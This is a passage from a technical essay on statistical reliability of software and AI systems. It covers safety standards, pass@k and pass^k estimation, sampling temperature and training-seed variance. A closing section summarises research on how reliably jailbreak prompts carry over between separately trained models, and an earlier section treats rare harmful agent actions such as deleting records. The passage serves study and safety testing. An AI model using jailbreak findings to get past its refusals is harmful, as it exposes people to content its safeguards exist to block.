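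These replies show that careful statistics can avoid both errors if the assessor knows about the counter and knows that the date matters. Ladkin accepts that software often depends on things its designers have not noticed, and he agrees with Daniels and Tudor that nobody can simply look up a number in Annex D.

The 2024 reply leaves the stronger arguments largely unanswered. Ladkin and colleagues mention the uncertain environment and the uncertain versions of software in use, but treat them as reasons to use probability. They are right, but someone still has to find the probability. In the chaotic program, the odds of two to one come from a known formula. An assessor of real software doesn't know where the faults are and has to estimate the rate from a record of use. If that record comes from another profile or an earlier version, it may be weak evidence about the current program. Dependence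 between tests also remains a problem wherever the system cannot return to a known state.

How much this matters depends on the system. Littlewood and Strigini defend the simple model for reactor protection, where a year may pass between demands and the failure probability plausibly stays about the same. The simple model fits the refund agent much less well, because the agent's customers change and its underlying model can be replaced.

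Refusing to use statistics also has a drawback. Ladkin describes a company whose industrial sensors have run for decades without a software failure. Their software is older than the current edition of IEC 61508, so the standard nominally requires the company to rewrite it before using the sensors in a new safety-critical application. The company would then be replacing proven software with a program that has no operating record. Under Daniels and Tudor's position, the company could not count those decades of operation as evidence.

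### A network without a line to correct

The failures of a trained image classifier look systematic under the definitions in ISO 26262, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* describes them that way. But the usual remedies for systematic failures are harder to apply to a classifier. Programmers can check conventional code against its requirements and correct the faulty line. Nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, so developers supply examples. If the network misses a pedestrian in the rain, they can add pictures of rain and retrain it, but retraining may change its answers on other images. Retraining also produces a new version of the network, to which the old test record no longer applies.

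An engineer who rejects failure rates therefore has a harder problem with a network than with ordinary software. The alternative that Daniels and Tudor recommend depends on precise requirements, which are missing for the tasks people most want networks to do. To be consistent, the engineer would have to keep networks out of critical functions or put a conventional safeguard around them. Delseny and colleagues recommend an independent safeguard when a model's error rate is far above the acceptable risk, because more rigorous engineering of the model would not lower the error rate enough.

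In their 2021 white paper, they otherwise disagree with Daniels and Tudor. They argue that learned models suffer from random as well as systematic errors, and that a system's specification should include the model's acceptable error rate, as it does for hardware. Their reasoning is partly that a model varies with the sample of data used to train it. That sample is fixed by the time the model enters service, but their conclusion does not depend on this variation, because the images a car will meet are also uncertain.

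They also show how to convert an error rate into a failure rate. If a car's network has to recognise one obstacle a minute in a city and misses one in a thousand, it fails 0.06 times an hour, or about once in 17 hours. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, the same network fails once in 1,000 hours. Showing in advance that the error rate is low enough is much harder. Delseny and colleagues tried a standard theorem that limits how far a model's errors in use can exceed its errors on the training data. The theorem required about 10¹⁵ training examples for a model of moderate size and a margin of one in 100,000.

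Newer standards for cars cover failures of this kind. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), which deals with AI in road vehicles, lists "output insufficiencies", systematic errors and random hardware errors separately in its scope. Output insufficiencies resemble the cases covered by the earlier ISO 21448, where every component works as designed but the function cannot cope with the situation. ISO 21448 includes an example in which engineers estimate how often drivers have rear-end collisions without automatic braking and calculate how many kilometres of data they need to validate the braking system.

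The general standards are at an earlier stage. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a technical report on AI and functional safety in January 2024 and are preparing a fuller specification. The part with worked examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

In aviation, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) anticipates that regulators will require numerical safety targets for learned components in addition to assurance levels. It includes a network's failure probability in a fault tree, which it acknowledges is a departure from normal practice. The network detects "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. It processes 12 images of each sign, and the system reports the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The system must not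 miss a sign in more than two of every 10,000 taxi operations.

If misses in different images were independent, a network that misses the sign in 10 percent of images would easily meet this target, because the probability of seven or more misses among the 12 images would be about 5 in 100,000. But the images come from one camera approaching one sign, so they are far from independent, as the paper acknowledges. It uses the calculation only to set the requirement and calls for verification on realistic image sequences. In the worst case, a network with the same 10 percent miss rate per image would miss the same signs in all 12 images. The system would then overlook one sign in ten, about 2,000 times as many as the calculation suggests.

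## The view that chance lies in sampling, with pass@k and pass^k

A language model that fails at a task may succeed on another run, unlike an image classifier given the same image twice. Researchers who evaluate language models therefore usually treat each attempt at a task x as a coin toss that succeeds with probability p(x). *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats the variation between runs as a normal consequence of sampling and as something a test should measure.

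Milletarì and Kundu hold fixed the model, the software around it and its environment. Changing any of these, or the temperature, gives the task a new probability p(x), so p(x) measures how hard the task is for one agent only. They compare the task to a school assignment, which has an intended level of difficulty but is harder for some students than for others.

### What the temperature does

The lower the temperature, the more likely the model is to pick the token with the highest score, as in the refund agent's choice between "under" and "approved".

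Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 0.8, dividing the scores by the temperature gives 2.5, 1.25 and 0. Their exponentials are 12.18, 3.49 and 1, which add up to 16.67, so the highest-scoring token has a probability of 12.18/16.67, or 73 percent. At a temperature of 0.2, the same steps give it a probability of 99 percent.

| Score | Probability at T = 0.2 | Probability at T = 0.8 |
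|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.3% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 20.9% |
| 0 | 0.005% | 6.0% |

The better temperature depends on which token is right and how many attempts the model gets. If the leading token is right, a single attempt succeeds 99 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.2 but only 73 percent of the time at 0.8. If the last token is right, 100 attempts will almost certainly include a success at 0.8 but have only about a 0.5 percent chance of including one at 0.2.

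In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) observed this effect in Codex, a family of early OpenAI models for writing programs. For a model with 679 million weights, the best temperature was 0.2 when it had one attempt at each problem and 0.8 when it had 100. The higher temperature produced more varied programs, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of them worked.

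A low temperature isn't always best, even for a single attempt. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding agent DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4 percent at zero. Another agent, Devstral-2, did about equally well at 0.2 and at zero. Always choosing the most likely token does not necessarily produce the sequence of steps most likely to solve the task. The results also still varied at zero.

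Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens. Chen and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95 percent. This would have prevented the refund agent's unlucky "approved", because the right token had a probability of 98.2 percent at a temperature of 1 and would have been the only one kept. The model with the blind spot for gift returns could still have made its error, because it gave the wrong token a probability of 30 percent, too high for the sampler to discard.

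### One early choice

Each token becomes part of the input for all the later ones, so an early choice can matter far more than a late one. Suppose a coding agent has to decide which of two files to open first. It opens the right one with probability 0.7 and then solves the task 90 percent of the time. If it opens the wrong one, it usually tries to repair code that was never broken, and solves the task only 20 percent of the time. Then

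p(x) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

If a single token determines which file the agent opens, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds of opening the right one, from 7:3 to 49:9. The agent then opens the right file 84 percent of the time, and p(x) rises to 0.79 if nothing else changes.

The environment's output makes two runs diverge further. An agent that opens a different file gets different text, which becomes input for its next step. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore consider both tool output and the model's own tokens when they look for the point where two runs diverge.

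An agent cannot undo some early choices. In the online shop that Yao and colleagues built to test agents, the agent may call the exchange tool only once per order, so it has to collect all the items first. In one failed run, a customer wanted to exchange two items, but the agent exchanged one straight away and then could not exchange the other. Another draw might have avoided the mistake, but no later token in that run could repair it.

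### Three success rates

Researchers summarise repeated attempts with three measures, where k is the number of independent attempts at the same task:

pass@1 = the average of p(x) over tasks,

pass@k = the average of 1 − (1 − p(x))^k over tasks,

pass^k = the average of p(x)^k over tasks.

The first is the ordinary success rate. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is one minus the probability that they all fail, (1 − p(x))^k. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the probability that all k attempts succeed.

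The idea behind pass@k appeared before the name, in *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019). *SPoC* describes a system that translated line-by-line descriptions of programs into C++ code. A model proposed up to 100 translations of each line, and a search tried combinations of them, starting with the most probable. In each trial, the system compiled one program and ran it on a set of tests. The main measure was the "success rate at B", the share of programs the system got right within B trials. With 100 trials, the best method reached 44.7 percent.

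This search worked down a ranked list instead of sampling, so p(x) played no part in it. Even with unlimited trials, it could have solved at most 55.2 percent of the programs in one test set, because in the other 44.8 percent at least one line had no correct translation among the candidates.

Chen and colleagues credit pass@k to Kulal's paper and applied it to random samples. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 short programming problems, each with tests that a correct program must pass. Codex solved 28.8 percent of them with one sample per problem and 70.2 percent with 100. Chen and colleagues give Codex's success probability on three of the problems, and the other columns in this table are calculated from those probabilities.

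| Problem | p(x) | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Add up the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| Decode text with its letters shifted in groups of three | 0.005 | 5% | 39% | 0% |
| Average | 0.358 | 63% | 80% | 12% |

Pass@10 has to be calculated for each problem before averaging, because the first problem being easy doesn't raise the chance of solving the hardest one in ten attempts. Averaging the three probabilities first and then applying the formula would give 1 − (1 − 0.358)^10, or 99 percent, instead of the correct 63 percent.

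Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k three years later. They argued that a programmer can use one good attempt among many, but an agent serving customers has to get the same request right each time. They ran the agent at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so much of the variation probably came from the customer's wording. Their pass^k therefore measures both the agent's luck and how well it handles the same request in different words.

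Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) call pass@3 a capability ceiling and pass^3 a reliability floor in *Claw-Eval*, a set of 300 tasks for agents. These names are misleading because both measures depend on k, the number of attempts. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-step tasks in real products, Kimi-K3 solved 87.6 percent of tasks at least once in three attempts and 58.8 percent all three times. With ten attempts, the first figure would probably be higher and the second lower. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the agent can ever solve, and pass^k approaches the share that it never fails.

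### Estimating them from repeated runs

Nobody knows p(x), so testers have to estimate pass@k and pass^k from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. The standard estimates for that task are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

pass^k ≈ C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and zero if b is larger than a. Testers then average the estimates over tasks. Chen and colleagues introduced the first formula and Yao and colleagues the second.

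Both formulas use all C(n, k) possible groups of k runs out of the n. All k runs succeeded in C(c, k) of these groups, and all k failed in C(n − c, k). With eight successes in ten runs and k = 2, there are 45 pairs of runs. Both runs succeeded in 28 pairs and both failed in one, so the estimates are 28/45, or 62 percent, for pass^2 and 44/45, or 98 percent, for pass@2.

These estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average over many repetitions of the whole test. The k runs in any group are independent, so they all succeed with probability p(x)^k. Averaging over the groups doesn't change this expected value.

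Putting the observed success rate c/n straight into the power formulas, as (c/n)^k and 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives biased estimates. For a task with p(x) = 0.5, the true pass^2 is 0.25 and the true pass@2 is 0.75, but the estimates from two runs average 0.375 and 0.625.

| Successes in two runs | Probability | pass^2 from c/n | pass^2, standard estimate | pass@2 from c/n | pass@2, standard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
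| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

The power formulas overstate pass^2 and understate pass@2. They are equivalent to drawing k of the n runs with replacement, so the same run can count more than once. With one success and one failure, the power formula for pass^2 includes the chance of drawing the single success twice.

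The bias also distorts comparisons, because a team could make its model look better just by drawing more samples. Chen and colleagues found that the power formula underestimates pass@k even when n is more than five times k, and that the estimate rises as n grows. They took 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

When n equals k, the standard estimate of pass^k for a task is 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise. In *WRIT*, a method for producing training examples for customer-service agents, Gu, Han and Zhou (2026) ran each task four times. Their pass^4 is therefore the share of tasks that the agent solved in all four runs.

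### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two agents both have a pass@1 of 80 percent. Agent A has an 80 percent chance of solving each task on any attempt. Agent B always solves the same 80 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| k | Agent A, pass@k | Agent A, pass^k | Agent B, pass@k | Agent B, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 80% | 80% |
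| 4 | 99.8% | 41% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 99.9997% | 17% | 80% | 80% |

For Agent A, pass^8 is 0.8^8, or about 17 percent, and pass@8 is 1 − 0.2^8, or nearly 100 percent. Agent B's pass^k and pass@k don't change with k because, like the deterministic program of classical reliability theory, it gets the same result every time it repeats a task.

If Agent A fails and somebody notices, a second attempt will probably succeed. Retrying Agent B is useless, but running each task once shows which ones it cannot do, and the shop can send those to a person. The shop cannot sort tasks this way for Agent A, which can fail at any of them.

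Both agents fail equally often on a stream of varied requests. If eight customers bring eight tasks drawn independently from the operational profile, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.8^8, or about 17 percent, for Agent B as well, because each customer has a 20 percent chance of bringing a task that it cannot do. Agent B's pass^8 of 80 percent applies to eight attempts at the same task, so a shop that read it as the chance of satisfying eight customers in a row would greatly overestimate that chance.

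### Eight successes in ten runs

Suppose a tester who doesn't know Agent A's success probability runs it ten times on one task and sees eight successes. The tester would estimate pass^8 as C(8, 8)/C(10, 8), which is 1/45, or 2.2 percent. Eight successes is the most likely result for this agent, but its true pass^8 is 16.8 percent.

| Successes in ten runs | Probability for Agent A | Estimate of pass^8 |
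|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% |

Weighting the last column by the middle one gives 16.8 percent, so the estimate is right on average. But it is far too low in most tests and far too high in about one in nine, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Milletarì and Kundu derive the general formula for the estimate's variance.

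*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a PayPal framework for testing agents on simulated customers with different personalities, uses the same figures of eight successes in ten. It presents the 2.2 percent as the chance that eight users in a row will all have a good experience. This confuses an unstable estimate with the probability it estimates. If the true success rate is 80 percent, the chance is 16.8 percent. A Bayesian who initially treated all success rates as equally likely would, after seeing eight successes in ten, give the next eight attempts a 17 percent chance of all succeeding. The paper's interpretation also requires all eight users to bring the same task.

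In one of their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues ran a customer-support agent 16 times on each combination of task and personality. When the task was to check whether a customer was eligible for a refund, pass@1 ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 across personalities and pass^8 from 0.23 to 0.50. A single failed run accounts for the seemingly large difference in reliability between the two pass^8 values, since 14 successes in 16 runs give an estimate of 0.23 and 15 give 0.50.

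One remedy is to make n much larger than k. With 80 successes in 100 runs, the estimate of pass^8 is 15.6 percent, close to the true value. Averaging over many tasks also helps. If an agent had a success probability of 0.8 on each of the 115 retail tasks in Yao's benchmark, ten runs per task would estimate its average pass^8 with a standard error of about three percentage points, although the estimate for any single task would still be too noisy to be of much use.

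### Tests mistaken for attempts

Jiang and colleagues describe another error, in benchmark code that sets n to the number of tests a program has to pass instead of the number of times the agent attempted the task. Suppose an agent writes one program, which passes four out of ten tests. With n = 10, c = 4 and k = 5, the formula gives a pass@5 of 97.6 percent. If the program instead passed two out of five tests, the formula would give 100 percent. In both cases the agent made one attempt and failed, because its program didn't pass every test.

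A program that passes most of its tests has still failed the task, and the tests do not count as independent attempts at it. In a small pilot by Jiang and colleagues, a coding agent worked on five problems from real software projects. Its solutions passed 80 percent of the hidden tests on average, but it fully solved only one problem in five.

They propose to call the correctly calculated figure "reliability@k" and say it suits engineers who run an agent once and need it to work. But their formula is still the one for pass@k, so an agent that succeeds on half of its attempts would have a reliability@5 of 97 percent. Those engineers need pass@1, which would be 50 percent for the same agent.

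### Choosing a measure

Pass@k suits tasks where there is a reliable way to identify a correct attempt. A programmer can run tests on 100 programs and keep one that passes, and a mathematician can put 100 attempted proofs through a proof checker. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k in effect assumes an oracle that already knows the tests. One version of Codex they tested solved 37.7 percent of problems with one sample per problem, and 77.5 percent when they used the benchmark's own tests to choose among 100 samples. When they instead chose the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, which requires no tests, it solved 44.5 percent, so most of the gain from repeated sampling depended on having the tests.

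Weak checkers cause a similar loss. Kulal and colleagues hid some of the tests from their system, because a program can pass the tests it was selected on and still be wrong. If a checker accepts bad attempts, pass@k overstates how often users will get a correct result.

Anyone who relies on retries also assumes that a failed attempt does no damage. A programmer can delete a bad program, but a shop can't always recover a refund sent to the wrong customer. Yao and colleagues note that an agent in real use has only one chance to serve the user. Even harmless retries take time and money, which Milletarì and Kundu consider a serious drawback for long tasks. One success takes 1/p(x) attempts on average, which is 1.25 for Agent A but 200 for Codex on its hardest example problem.

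Pass^k suits tasks that an agent repeats and must get right every time, such as a monthly payroll calculation. K should be the number of repetitions that matter to the user. For twelve monthly payrolls, a success probability of 99 percent gives a pass^12 of 89 percent, so roughly one company in nine would have at least one incorrect payroll a year. If a shop only wants to know how many refunds will go wrong next month, it needs the ordinary success rate, weighted by its operational profile.

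### Acts that should never happen

For a harmful act, such as deleting a customer's records, the question is whether the agent will ever do it. If each use carries a probability q of the act, and the uses are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in n uses is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

This has the same form as pass@k, with harm in place of success and the total number of uses in place of k. Here q is the probability of harm on a given task when that task recurs, or the average probability over the operational profile when requests vary.

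An agent that deletes records once in 10,000 uses would look excellent on any of the benchmarks above, but it has a 63 percent chance of deleting records at least once over 10,000 uses. To keep the chance below 5 percent over a million uses, q would have to be below about one in 20 million. By the 3/p rule for failure-free testing, showing with 95 percent confidence that q is this low would take about 60 million runs without a deletion.

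Benchmarks can penalise harmful acts heavily yet fail to detect rare ones. Ye and colleagues wrote 125 rules about forbidden actions and multiplied each attempt's score by a safety score, which falls to zero if the agent breaks any rule. But they ran each task only three times, and an act with a 1 percent probability in each run will not occur in any of the three 97 percent of the time.

The measured failure rate also depends on how many violations the grader detects. In the same work, an ordinary language-model judge missed 44 percent of the safety violations that the full grading system found by also checking logs and other records. If a tester used a judge like this and counted one violation in 10,000 runs, the true rate would be about one in 5,600. The chance of at least one violation in the next 10,000 uses would then be 83 percent, rather than the 63 percent implied by the tester's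 count.

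## The view that chance lies in the training run

If a deployed model is one random draw from the models its training recipe could have produced, its users face that model's failure probabilities, q_s(x) on each input x and P_s overall. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, counts everything except the random seed as part of the recipe. Researchers can measure the seed's effect by training many times with different seeds and comparing the models, whether that effect is true chance or only reflects our ignorance.

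### Where chance enters training

Training starts from random weights for a practical reason. If all the units in a layer started with equal weights, they would compute the same thing, receive the same corrections and never learn different features. The training program then goes through the examples in small batches and adjusts the weights after each one:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η g(θ_t, B_t).

Here θ_t is all the weights after t steps, B_t is the next batch, g is the gradient (the direction in which the error on that batch rises fastest) and η is the step size. The program shuffles the examples, so the seed also determines the order of the batches.

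Many training methods add further randomness. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network doesn't depend on a few of them. Image classifiers often train on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of each picture. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training material. It samples several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. A good strategy that is never sampled earns no reward, so luck in sampling can affect what the model learns.

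Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the chance. Graphics chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary between runs. Because computers round, the order can change the total. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 gets 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *MGhana-ST* (2026), a speech-translation project whose seed controls the initial weights, batch order and dropout, warns that two runs with the same seed may still differ.

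Researchers disagree about which source matters most. Jordan lists two earlier studies in which the initial weights mattered more than the data order and one in which the data order mattered more. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measured the sources separately for an image generator that learns with fresh random noise at every step. When all the sources varied, the image-quality score had a standard deviation of 0.438 between seeds. Varying only the noise gave 0.336, only the initial weights 0.294, and only the data order 0.221. If the sources acted independently, their variances would add up to the total variance of 0.192. They add up to 0.248, so their effects overlap, and any one source alone produces at least half of the full standard deviation.

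Experiments on language models provide similar evidence. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) averaged the outputs of several models, which helps only if the models differ. Varying either the initial weights or the data order alone gave most of the benefit of varying both.

### How one changed weight leads to another model

Small differences can grow because the gradient in the update formula depends on the current weights. A small change in one weight alters the next correction to many others, and those changes alter the correction after that.

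Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated this process in image classifiers. They trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it and slightly changed the copy's weights. They trained both networks on the same batches in the same order, with no other randomness. After training, they tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two. If these intermediate networks made much larger errors than either original, training had led the pair to different solutions.

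Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make two networks diverge. The same change had much less effect only half a percent of the way through training, and by the halfway point only changes about a tenth the size of the initial weights still made a difference. Reordering the units to match the two networks did not remove the gap between them, which suggests that they had learned different functions. The comparison with chaotic weather is loose, however, because the distance between the networks did not grow exponentially.

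Summers and Dinneen had reported a similar result in 2021. According to Jordan, they found that changing one bit of the starting weights produced as much disagreement between the final networks as changing the whole seed. Jordan repeated the experiment and confirmed this, though the result depended on how long training lasted. This sensitivity would explain why the sources of randomness overlap, since the others add less variation once any one of them has changed the course of training.

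### Similar scores, different mistakes

Every run of a training recipe reduces the error on the same data, and many different settings of the weights do this about equally well. The data determine the answers to clear cases but leave borderline ones open. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification. The data and the test score do not single out one model, and models with the same test score can behave differently in use. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, cite that work as showing that runs with nearly equal accuracy can disagree on individual predictions and on measures of bias.

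Jordan trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 60,000 times at each of four durations. After the longest training, the networks classified 94.42 percent of the 10,000 test images correctly on average, but only 36.2 percent of them classified one particular image correctly, and 60.7 percent another. Jordan also cites an earlier finding that two networks trained the same way disagree about as often as each is wrong. For these networks, that means different labels on roughly 560 images, although their total scores typically differ by only about 20 images.

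### The case that the variation is mostly harmless

A difference of 20 images can look important to a team comparing two recipes. Jordan argues that nearly all of such a difference comes from the particular images in the test set. He split the test images into two halves and picked the quarter of the networks that did best on the first half. On the second half, those networks beat the average by only 0.02 percentage points. A developer who trains many times and keeps the highest scorer would therefore gain almost nothing on new images.

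The reason is that the networks' errors are almost independent of each other. If they were fully independent, the two images above would both be right in 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97 percent, of the networks. The observed share was 21.83 percent. With independent errors, the variance of the test score is

(1/n²) × the sum of ε_i(1 − ε_i) over the n test images,

where ε_i is the share of runs that get image i wrong. This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and Jordan observed 0.149. Only the excess reflects real differences in quality. It comes to the square root of 0.149² − 0.145², or about 0.03 points, so P_s hardly depends on the seed even though q_s(x) depends on it heavily for many images.

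Jordan also shows that some variation in test scores is unavoidable. Suppose there are two classes, and a fraction a of the runs puts a given image in class 1. Other researchers had found in practice that, among images with the same value of a, a fraction of about a belongs to class 1. The average error rate on these images is then a(1 − a) + (1 − a)a = 2a(1 − a). The variance between runs is a(1 − a) for each image, which is half the error rate. A training recipe with error rate e therefore has a score variance of about e/(2n) on n images. With a 5 percent error rate and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.16 points, even if all the models are equally good. The formula predicted the spread very closely on 511 two-class tasks.

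This argument is strong when applied to ordinary classifiers in stable use. If a company cares only about the total number of errors and its inputs resemble the training data, it has little reason to worry about the seed. Jordan found two exceptions. One was fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task, when that training is unstable. When he fine-tuned a language model called BERT-large 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, its true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, ten times that of the smaller BERT-base. The other was a change of inputs. Among 1,000 classifiers trained on photographs, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs but 0.257 on sketches.

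The refund agent's blind spot would be a further exception. When errors are independent, a failure on one input gives no information about other inputs, but a model with the blind spot fails on every gift return. Errors grouped like this don't cancel out, so P_s can vary with the seed. Jordan looked for such groups and found only five pairs of test images whose errors departed from independence by more than 2 percent. However, his test images were much like the training images, and a blind spot is most likely to go unnoticed on rare kinds of request.

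### Larger differences in language models

Language models often fall under Jordan's exceptions, because developers fine-tune them and people use them on tasks unlike the training data. Their scores can also vary without fine-tuning. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among 1.3-billion-weight models trained with eight different seeds. The differences were still substantial when the data order stayed the same. The models' ability to predict text was relatively stable, so a developer who tracked only that measure would miss most of the variation in accuracy.

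In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing training data before they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed.

| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers missing the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
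| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they gave up five conclusions. The sampler did not contribute to this range, because the models always chose the most likely token. The usual margin of error, which reflects the choice of the 1,000 test questions, was plus or minus 3.4 points, and they judged the training variation to be about twice as large.

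That ratio is uncertain because two of the three runs almost agree, so the spread depends on one bad run. The 95 percent interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The model from the bad run also often left out the line meant for its answer, so part of its drop may be due to formatting. Other behaviour varied little between runs. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words.

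Kirouane and Petrocheilos also calculated how many runs a reliable comparison would take. To detect a difference Δ between two recipes with 90 percent probability at the 5 percent significance level, a team needs about

2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ at 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 runs per recipe and one of 3.2 points takes 40. They could not afford either.

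### Which stage of training matters

Most language models first learn to predict a large body of text, which is called pretraining, and then go through one or more rounds of further training. Each stage has its own seed. In *GSLM2*, Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026) varied the seeds of two stages of a speech system separately. An encoder turns recorded speech into a sequence of units, and a language model then learns to predict those units. They trained eight encoders with different seeds, and trained the language model with eight seeds on the output of one encoder. The table gives the standard deviation of the accuracy due to each stage, in percentage points, and shares calculated from these figures.

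| Task | Encoder | Language model | Encoder's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a real word from an invented one | 0.99 | 0.16 | 98% |
| Tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one | 0.97 | 0.38 | 87% |
| Tell the right story ending from a random one | 1.05 | 0.60 | 75% |
| Tell the right story ending from a plausible wrong one | 0.88 | 0.62 | 67% |

Eight more language-model runs with the same seed differed by 0.02 to 0.15 points, so nondeterminism played a small part here. The shares assume that the effects of the two stages are additive, and they come from small models. The spread also depends on the recipe. An older encoder design had a standard deviation of 2.50 points on the word task, compared with 0.99 for the new one.

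Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found that the early stage had an even stronger effect. They pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines joining cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the final test mixed the two groups.

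The models' pretraining losses were within 5 percent of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Only 15 models exceeded 30 percent, and only two of those were among the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss, so choosing models by loss would have missed most of them. Tests on the familiar kind of problem would not have identified them either, because the typical model got 89 percent of such problems right. A new fine-tuning seed usually changed the result much less than a new pretraining seed.

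Yang and Park traced the difference to how each model represented the cities internally. When they trained two poor models to copy a good model's internal representation, accuracy on the mixed problems rose to 28 and 27 percent. Training them to copy its outputs left accuracy at about 7 percent. The task is artificial and its mixed problems were chosen to be unlike the fine-tuning examples, so the sevenfold range doesn't indicate how much models would vary on everyday tasks. The experiment does show that a difference ordinary tests miss can affect how a model performs on a new kind of input.

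### Seeds and safety behaviour

Chang and colleagues asked whether safety training makes different runs fail in the same places. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with harmful requests that it has learned to refuse. They started with 75 pretrained models of a billion weights each, from three training runs on each of 25 datasets. They then applied the same safety training to each model in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each prompt, the share of a model's responses that were not refusals estimates q_s(x).

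They then measured how closely these rates matched between models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses. They also counted how often a prompt that succeeded at least nine times in ten on one model also did so on the other.

| What the two models share | Correlation between rates | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
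| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Repeating the safety training left almost the same weak points, but repeating the pretraining moved them nearly as much as changing the data did. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) report a comparable result for classifiers, whose predictions varied more with the seed than with a resampling of the training data.

Reusing the pretraining seed did not reproduce the same weak points. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice from its original seed, and the new models' weak points correlated at only 0.844 with the original's and with each other's. A developer who loses the weights can't expect to recover the same model from its seed and data.

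These differences affect safety testing. Among 91 ways of wrapping a harmful request, the one that worked best on a model was still the best in 67 percent of comparisons after new safety training, but in only 27 percent after a new pretraining run. Still, the tenth of prompts that succeeded most often against one model succeeded only about 7 percent less often against a model from another run on the same data. A company that replaces its pretrained model should repeat its search for jailbreaks, but expect many of the old ones to work.

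The choice of data accounted for 49 percent of the variance in the models' overall failure rates, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the safety-training seed for 19 percent. A model's rate typically differed from the average for its data by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as the averages for different data differed from each other. The automatic judge missed many refusals, so the rates are too high, but human labels on four of the models showed the same contrast between shared and separate pretraining runs.

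For larger models, the evidence covers only the later stages of training. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds of safety fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, under three recipes. Between seeds, the rate of unsafe answers differed by at most 2.3 percentage points, and the rate of refusing harmless requests by at most 8 points. A comparison of two seeds can easily miss an occasional bad run like the one in the Greek experiment.

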